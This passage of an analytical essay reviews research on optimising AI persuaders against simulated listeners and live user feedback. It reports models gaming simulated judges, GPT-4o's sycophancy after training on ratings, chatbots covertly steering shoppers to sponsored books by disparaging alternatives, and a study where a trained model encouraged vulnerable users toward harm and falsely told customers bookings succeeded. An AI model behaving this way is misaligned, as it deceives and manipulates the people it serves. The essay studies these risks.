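A developer who used either of the prompted listeners to choose a persuader would have ranked the naive persuader, which only repeats its claim, above at least four leading models. The study didn't test the naive persuader on people, but it would be surprising if stating a claim four times persuaded them better than arguing for it.

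The Bayesian listener looks much better here, but the evidence that it resembles people is weaker. A language model judge, which is another proxy, scored its conversations at 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, against 80 for real participants and 64 to 65 for the prompted listeners. Moore and colleagues also compared the listeners' final beliefs with those of people who had started from similar beliefs. The average errors were almost identical, at 0.143 for the Bayesian listener and 0.145 for both prompted ones. Using one person to predict another gave a larger error, 0.151. A forecast near the average will usually beat a single person's answer, which includes that person's quirks, so this result doesn't mean the simulators are more humanlike than real people.

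The network also takes work to set up, since each of the 27 claims needed its own graph. A language model still scores every argument, so a persuader might learn to write arguments that get high scores without being convincing. Nobody has yet tried to optimise a persuader against the network.

### Training a persuader on simulated listeners

Several groups have optimised against prompted listeners. In an earlier paper, *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and Jiaxuan You trained Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, on about 2,700 claims from debate sites and similar sources. The only listener in training was Llama-3.1-8B, which stated its position on a seven-point scale, and the persuader's reward was the change in that position. They then tested the trained persuader on two other listeners. The table shows the average change in position over three rounds of conversation,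 with DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model that had no such training, for comparison.

| AI listener | Small model before training | After training | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |

Training nearly doubled the small model's effect on the listener it had practised on and also increased its effect on the other two. Cheng and You take this as a sign that the model had not simply learned to exploit one listener. That is reasonable, but the three listeners may share weaknesses, since companies train most chat models on similar text and reward them for being agreeable.

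The choice of listener mattered far more than the training. Switching the listener from Llama to Mistral raised the untrained persuader's score by 1.13 points, while training raised it by 0.17. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral by 1.48 points, about a quarter of the scale, and Llama by 0.23, about 4%. In the microtargeting experiment with GPT-4, a short generic message moved people by about 6% of the scale. The comparison is rough because the topics and persuaders differed, but Mistral seems far too easy to persuade.

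People took part in this project only as reviewers. Forty-five of them read 149 conversations and, on the whole, judged the listener's changes of position reasonable. This is evidence that the listener behaves reasonably in ordinary conversations with an untrained persuader, but it doesn't show that the trained persuader would do any better with people.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a trained model on people. They had two small open models write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each task, a model wrote two versions, and 20 personas played by GPT-4o-mini each picked one. They then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the personas' comments.

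The simulated audience preferred the trained models' output to what the same models produced before training slightly more often than not, with win rates from 50.1% to 57.5%. For the human test, El and Zou used sales pitches from the Llama model trained by the second method, which had won 55.9% of simulated comparisons. People saw the model's descriptions of a product from before and after training side by side and said which would make them more likely to buy it. They chose the one from after training in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%.

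The gain carried over to people almost exactly. This is the best evidence that a simulated audience can improve persuasion, but it covers only one task and one model. The selection was also mild, since each training example was the better of only two pitches, and the model went through the data once. People compared the pitches side by side and spent no money. If each person judged several products, the margin of error is wider than the usual three points or so.

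El and Zou found that harmful content increased after the training in nine of ten comparisons, each covering one model and one type of harm. For the Llama model that people tested, the share of pitches with false claims about products rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. That increase is too small to explain why people preferred six more pitches in every hundred. The largest change was in the other model's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, although the prompts told the model to stay truthful. In Llama's posts, that share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

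### Why search finds artificial weaknesses

Like a learned judge, a simulator can give its highest scores to letters that wouldn't persuade people, and these false effects can be much larger than real ones. In the running example, a very good letter is two or three points better than an average one. In the internet censorship case, repetition moved the simulated listener by 89 points. One letter that triggers a reaction of that size will outscore all the good letters, however many there are.

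Simulated readers also lack some of the limits in human readers that keep persuaders in check. They finish every letter, however long. They don't get bored, resent being pushed or wonder who is paying for the campaign, unless the prompt or training gives them a reason to. Companies train chat models to follow instructions and accept what users tell them, which makes the models useful as assistants but unlike sceptical voters. A search will therefore tend to produce letters that are longer and more insistent than people would tolerate. The success of the naive persuader fits this account, as does the earlier finding that meaningless padding made arguments more persuasive to AI listeners.

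Such letters should be rare among sixteen ordinary drafts, but reinforcement learning can make them common. El and Zou's test on people is reassuring about mild selection, but we can't use it to judge the 1,000-draft column of the table.

A campaign could test that column directly. For each of many issues, the simulator would choose the best of 1,000 letters. The campaign would then send half of its readers a chosen letter and the other half a random one, and compare the results. If ρ holds at 0.3, the chosen letters should be 0.97 pp better. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 13,300 readers, at a cost of about $33,000.

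Testing the drafts a simulator scores highest is cheaper than confirming the ρ of 0.3 among ordinary drafts. The most efficient way to confirm that correlation is to give every reader a different letter and check whether higher-scoring letters go with higher support, since letters cost almost nothing and readers are the main expense. Even so, it would take about 35,000 people. The two tests also answer different questions, because a simulator could be accurate on ordinary drafts but wrong about the ones it scores highest.

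### Mixed listeners and fresh human data

One remedy is to average the scores of several simulators, so that a letter has to fool all of them. This helps less if the simulators make the same mistakes. The table starts from simulators that each have a ρ of 0.3.

| Share of the error variance that all simulators have in common | ρ with four simulators | ρ with an unlimited number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 1.00 |
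| Half | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Four fifths | 0.32 | 0.33 |

If the simulators are all chat models with similar training, the last row may be closest to the truth. Listeners that follow different rules should have less in common. When Cheng and colleagues trained small persuaders against courts that updated their beliefs in various ways, the persuaders moved beliefs 2.5 to 12% more than those trained only against courts that followed Bayes' rule. The advantage held with GPT-5-mini as the listener. This is encouraging, but GPT-5-mini is also a language model, so the result isn't evidence about people.

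A developer can also screen simulators with messages that should fail, such as bare repetition, padding or an argument for the wrong side. These tests are easy to run and would have ruled out both prompted listeners in Moore and colleagues' study. But they catch only the weaknesses that somebody thought to test for, and a search can find others.

Data from people protects against both kinds. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study ways to combine simulated and human answers and to divide a budget between them. They consider simulated participants unreliable substitutes for people and recommend using them as an additional measurement.

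The basic method is to predict every respondent's answer, average the predictions over a large simulated sample, and then correct that average by the typical gap between real and predicted answers. A bad simulator makes the correction larger and the result less precise, but doesn't introduce bias. If predictions correlate with real answers at 0.5, a panel of 1,600 becomes about as informative as one of 2,130, and the best gain in the running example rises from 0.82 to 0.91 percentage points. The benefit is smaller if the campaign asked people their opinion before they read the letter, because that answer predicts much of the same variation.

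Using the simulator to screen drafts adds far more. Suppose a simulator with a ρ of 0.3 cuts 1,000 drafts to eight, and the panel of 1,600 people then chooses among those. The expected gain is about 1.6 pp, roughly what 16,000 people would achieve without the simulator. If the eight drafts it selects are no better than average, the campaign still gets the 0.8 pp that the panel would have gained by itself. The danger is that all eight are worse than average because they exploit the simulator and annoy people. The campaign can guard against this by replacing two of the eight with randomly chosen drafts, which would then tend to beat the other six in the panel test.

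A chatbot can't consult a panel during a conversation, so its developer has to rely on the simulator to choose each reply. The developer also has to check the simulator periodically by testing the replies it selects on people, then retrain it on the results. The retraining has to use replies from the current persuader, because the simulator's errors are likely to be largest on replies unlike those it learned from. If each check takes 13,300 readers, ten evenly spaced checks over a long training run would need 133,000 readers and cost about $330,000.

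## Learning from live users

A developer who uses simulated readers to train an AI system to persuade has to keep paying real people to check the results. A company with millions of customers can see what they click, how they rate a reply, whether they come back and what they buy, at almost no extra cost. The sceptics assume that an AI system would need either hired people or a good proxy to practise on, which overlooks companies that can use their own customers.

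One version of this reply uses the example of affiliate marketing, in which a website earns a commission when someone follows its link to a shop and buys something. A company could put such links in its chatbot's responses and train the model on the commissions. Unlike a simulated listener's rating, a sale is the result the seller wants, so on this view there is no gap between the score and the goal for the model to exploit. A large company that trained on real customers would then get much further than any hobbyist or university laboratory.

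### How many customers a test needs

Most people who read a sales pitch buy nothing, so a seller learns little from each reader. Suppose 2.0% of readers buy after one pitch and 2.2% after another. A seller needs to show each pitch to about 80,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table shows how this number changes with the purchase rate when the second pitch always produces 10% more sales.

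| Buyers with first pitch | Buyers with second pitch | People needed per pitch | Cost of paying both groups $2.50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 6,500 | $33,000 |
| 2% | 2.2% | 81,000 | $400,000 |
| 0.2% | 0.22% | 820,000 | $4.1 million |
| 0.02% | 0.022% | 8.2 million | $41 million |

Hardly anyone would pay survey respondents $400,000 to choose between two pitches, but large platforms routinely run tests of this size. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, studied 663 advertising experiments on Facebook. The median experiment had about 7.3 million users, enough to test 90 pitches on 80,000 people each. If a platform shows every pitch to an equal share of visitors, it sells as much during the test as it would, on average, with a pitch picked at random.

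Even at this scale, the selection formula gives diminishing returns. Suppose pitches have an average purchase rate of 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. With 7.3 million visitors, the best plan is to test about 150 pitches, and the winner would raise the purchase rate by about 0.22 points, or 11% more sales. With ten times as many visitors, the gain would be only about 0.29 points. Either gain would be valuable to a large seller, but about 98% of visitors would still not buy.

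### Why a record of sales is not enough

An affiliate earns its commission whether or not its link changed the buyer's mind. A chatbot trained on commissions could therefore do well by spotting people who had already decided to buy and giving them a link, but it would not have caused those sales. To measure how many sales the chatbot did cause, the company needs a randomised control group that doesn't get the pitch.

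Companies often try to avoid this by comparing people who saw an advertisement with people who didn't, and adjusting for the differences between them. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) checked such estimates against 15 randomised experiments on Facebook, each with between 2 million and 140 million users. Whenever the advertisement would have won the automatic auction for space on the screen of someone in the control group, Facebook showed the runner-up instead.

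In half of the experiments, the adjusted estimates of the increase in purchases were wrong by a factor of three, whichever method the researchers used. Most estimates were too high, though some were much too low. Targeting likely buyers explains only part of the error. People who spend more time online see more advertisements and also have more chances to buy, and rival advertisers' bids affect which advertisements people see.

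The 2022 study had more data to adjust with, including more than 5,000 facts about each user. It tried two methods. Matching compares people who saw the advertisement with people who didn't but had a similar predicted chance of seeing it. Double machine learning predicts both who sees the advertisement and who buys, then estimates the relationship between what the two predictions leave unexplained. The table gives the median estimated increase in each outcome.

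| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final step, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The published version, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), has slightly different figures but reaches the same conclusion. The researchers blame the data more than the methods, because advertising platforms don't usually record everything that decided each auction.

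A chatbot company may be in a better position. Its model writes each reply from a known input, usually with some randomness, so two people at the same point in similar conversations can get different replies by chance. If the company stores the whole input, it has recorded everything that determined the reply except chance, and its ordinary logs contain something close to millions of small experiments. Once a judge always picks the highest-scoring reply, the logs no longer contain these experiments, so the company would have to keep sending some users a randomly chosen reply.

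### Training on clicks

Meta trained a model on Facebook users' behaviour and tested it in a randomised experiment. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that rewrites an advertiser's text and offers several variations. The researchers collected past advertisements that differed only in wording, marked the version with the higher click rate as better, and trained a reward model on these pairs. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to write text that the reward model scored highly.

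For ten weeks in early 2024, 34,849 US advertisers had access to either this model or one that Meta had trained only to imitate good advertisements. The click rate was about 3.1% with the imitation model and 3.3% with this one, a relative gain of 6.7%. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be very small. All the researchers work or used to work for Meta, which sells the advertising.

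Some of the gain may come from having more variations to choose from, rather than from more persuasive wording. Advertisers who had the new model used 18.5% more variations but created about the same number of advertisements. Facebook shows the best-performing variations more often, so this part of the gain would come from best-of-N, with Facebook's users as the verifier.

Even with Meta's vast data on purchases, Jiang and colleagues trained on clicks, because purchases are so rare that the purchase rate is a far noisier measure. In Gordon and colleagues' experiments, advertising raised page views by a median of 29% but purchases by only 5%, which suggests that the choice of measure matters. A text that makes people curious can get many clicks from people who then buy nothing, and clicks are even weaker evidence of belief than of buying. Jiang and colleagues also had to penalise long texts,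 because the model tended to write too much.

### Steering people towards a product

Testing persuasion takes far fewer people when every participant has to choose something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick one book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better than the others on average. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

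Shoppers named the books they thought were promoted. The last column of the table shows the average share of each shopper's named books that were sponsored, with shoppers who noticed no promotion scored as zero.

| How the site promoted sponsored books | Shoppers who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
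| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The second and third rows are the cleanest comparison because only the chatbot's instructions changed. That change more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, and the five models did not differ significantly. A seller could detect an effect this large with about 30 shoppers in each group. Distinguishing a 61% success rate from a 63% one would take about 9,200 shoppers per chatbot version, which a large online shop could easily provide. So a shop could get most of this effect from an instruction alone, then use its sales data to look for small improvements.

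It is easier to influence which book people choose than whether they spend money. After choosing, shoppers could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbot created real conviction. Persuaded shoppers did value their choice about as much as the others did, but most people in every group preferred the dollar, even though books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. The result gives no sign that persuasion would increase a shop's total sales.

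When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of shoppers keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions, compared with 1.2 points for the search page. The 5-point drop represents roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book. The researchers later couldn't deliver the e-books and paid shoppers the retail price instead, but nobody knew this at the time.

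Sponsored books were more likely to win in conversations where the chatbot made the other books look worse, either by adding warnings about them or by describing them in a flat, brief way. These are correlations, since the researchers didn't control which tactics a model used. Still, a company that trained a model on sponsored sales would probably encourage such tactics if they work. Its sales figures would rise without showing how many customers would have preferred a book the chatbot had talked down.

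### Approval and return visits

A company also collects signals that have no direct connection to a sale, such as thumbs-up ratings and conversation length. These measure approval and engagement, but they don't reliably show whether a user's beliefs changed. A voter who opposes a tax may approve of a reply because it agrees with her, or argue with a chatbot for an hour without changing her view. She may also give a thumbs-down to the reply that eventually changes her mind.

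User approval can be misleading, as OpenAI found in April 2025. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the launch, automated evaluations generally looked good and a small randomised test suggested that users liked the new version, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the positive results and completed the launch on 25 April.

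The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It believes that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse. Its account doesn't separate the effects of the individual changes. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

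A larger test would not have prevented the mistake, because approval was the wrong target. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, so OpenAI could have measured approval almost perfectly. Approval is also a poor target for a persuader. The easiest way to win it is often to agree with people, which moves them further in the direction they already lean rather than towards the view a campaign has chosen.

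Engagement can also mislead, as one company found with its live users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes tests on an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. The chatbot, a small and now very old model, wrote four candidate replies, and a judge trained on past conversations chose one. The researchers tried different targets for the judge and followed new users for 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to having no judge.

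| What the judge predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will send another message | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The judge that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing people back, so a company that measured only conversation length would have chosen the wrong judge. Each figure in the last column has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, which means the gap between the first two rows could be smaller than it looks.

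Irvine and colleagues also varied the number of candidates, which the Levers experiments did not do within a single study. Conversations became 6.9% longer when the number of candidates rose from four to eight, and 13.6% longer when it rose from four to sixteen. If the first figure is right, the selection formula predicts 12.9% for the second, which is close to the result. The evidence is rough because the paper is an unfinished company draft that omits the margin of error for sixteen candidates. It also concerns engagement, not persuasion. But it shows that a learned judge still increased engagement among real users at sixteen candidates, with no sign of a plateau.

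Generating extra candidates can make users wait longer for a reply. Adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3.0%, and adding two shortened them by 6.1%. At that rate, a delay of four or five seconds would cancel the gain from going to sixteen candidates. A company can avoid much of the delay by generating the candidates in parallel, but it still has to pay for them.

### When a few users are easy to exploit

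A model that treats most users well can score well on average while exploiting a few. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on ratings could produce such a model. Language models played all the users and gave the ratings, and the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on this feedback over several rounds.

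In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. Most rated sensible advice highly, but a few gave better ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Even when these few made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while still giving the others appropriate advice. In another setting, where a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell customers that their booking had gone through.

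Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and learned to talk customers out of the trip instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training.

The vulnerable users may have been easier to identify in the simulation than in real life, because the researchers gave them background descriptions implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The researchers report that the result held when they removed this hint. Whether a model would learn the same behaviour from real users' ratings is still unknown, though the GPT-4o update makes it more plausible.

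Such harm would be hard to see in a company's totals. Suppose 2% of users normally complain, and bad advice raises that rate by ten percentage points among the 2% of users who are vulnerable. The overall rate would rise from 2.0% to 2.2%, and detecting that rise would take about 80,000 users per version. A large company could run that test, but the vulnerable users may not complain at all, because they rate the bad advice highly.

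### Asking users what they believe

A platform that wants to change beliefs can ask users what they believe instead of relying on clicks or ratings. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users answered a question about the tax, OpenAI would have 50,000 answers a week. That would be enough to test 22 letters in the panel example, where telling apart two letters that differ by one point takes about 2,200 readers per letter. OpenAI could also ask the same account holders again months later to find out which effects had faded.

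This would be a better verifier than any academic survey, and much cheaper. But a pushy message might drive away the people it annoyed before they reached the question, leaving the more contented ones to answer. A company that tested political messages on its customers would also risk a scandal, and even a large platform can't see how people vote.

### What one listener's replies reveal

A listener also gives feedback during the conversation, for example by naming an objection or asking for a source. A chatbot can adapt to this feedback without a survey or a judge of persuasion.

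Suppose a voter might oppose the tax for any of four reasons, all equally likely, and the chatbot has a good answer to each. If it presents the answers in random order, it needs two and a half attempts on average to reach the right one. If it first asks why she opposes the tax and she tells it, it needs only one. Reasoning for longer before the first message couldn't have reduced the number of attempts, because the chatbot had no information about which reason was hers.

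But adapting to a user is different from testing replies on her, because the first reply changes the person who reads the second. A second reply that fails might have worked if it had come first.

The button that lets users ask for a different reply comes closest to an exception, because it shows one person two answers to the same message. But the user reads the second answer after the first, and their choice shows which answer they prefer, not which would have changed their mind.

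A company can partly make up for this by pooling conversations. Thousands of other voters will have said that they rent and worry about bills, and the model will have answered them in different ways. A judge trained on what happened next can estimate which reply tends to work in that situation. In Irvine and colleagues' experiments, using the judge increased conversation length, and each tenfold increase in its training data added about 11 percentage points to that gain. The trend had not levelled off at 24 million examples. To train a similar judge for persuasion, the company would need as much data on changed beliefs, but users supply clicks and further messages far more readily than honest answers about what they now think.
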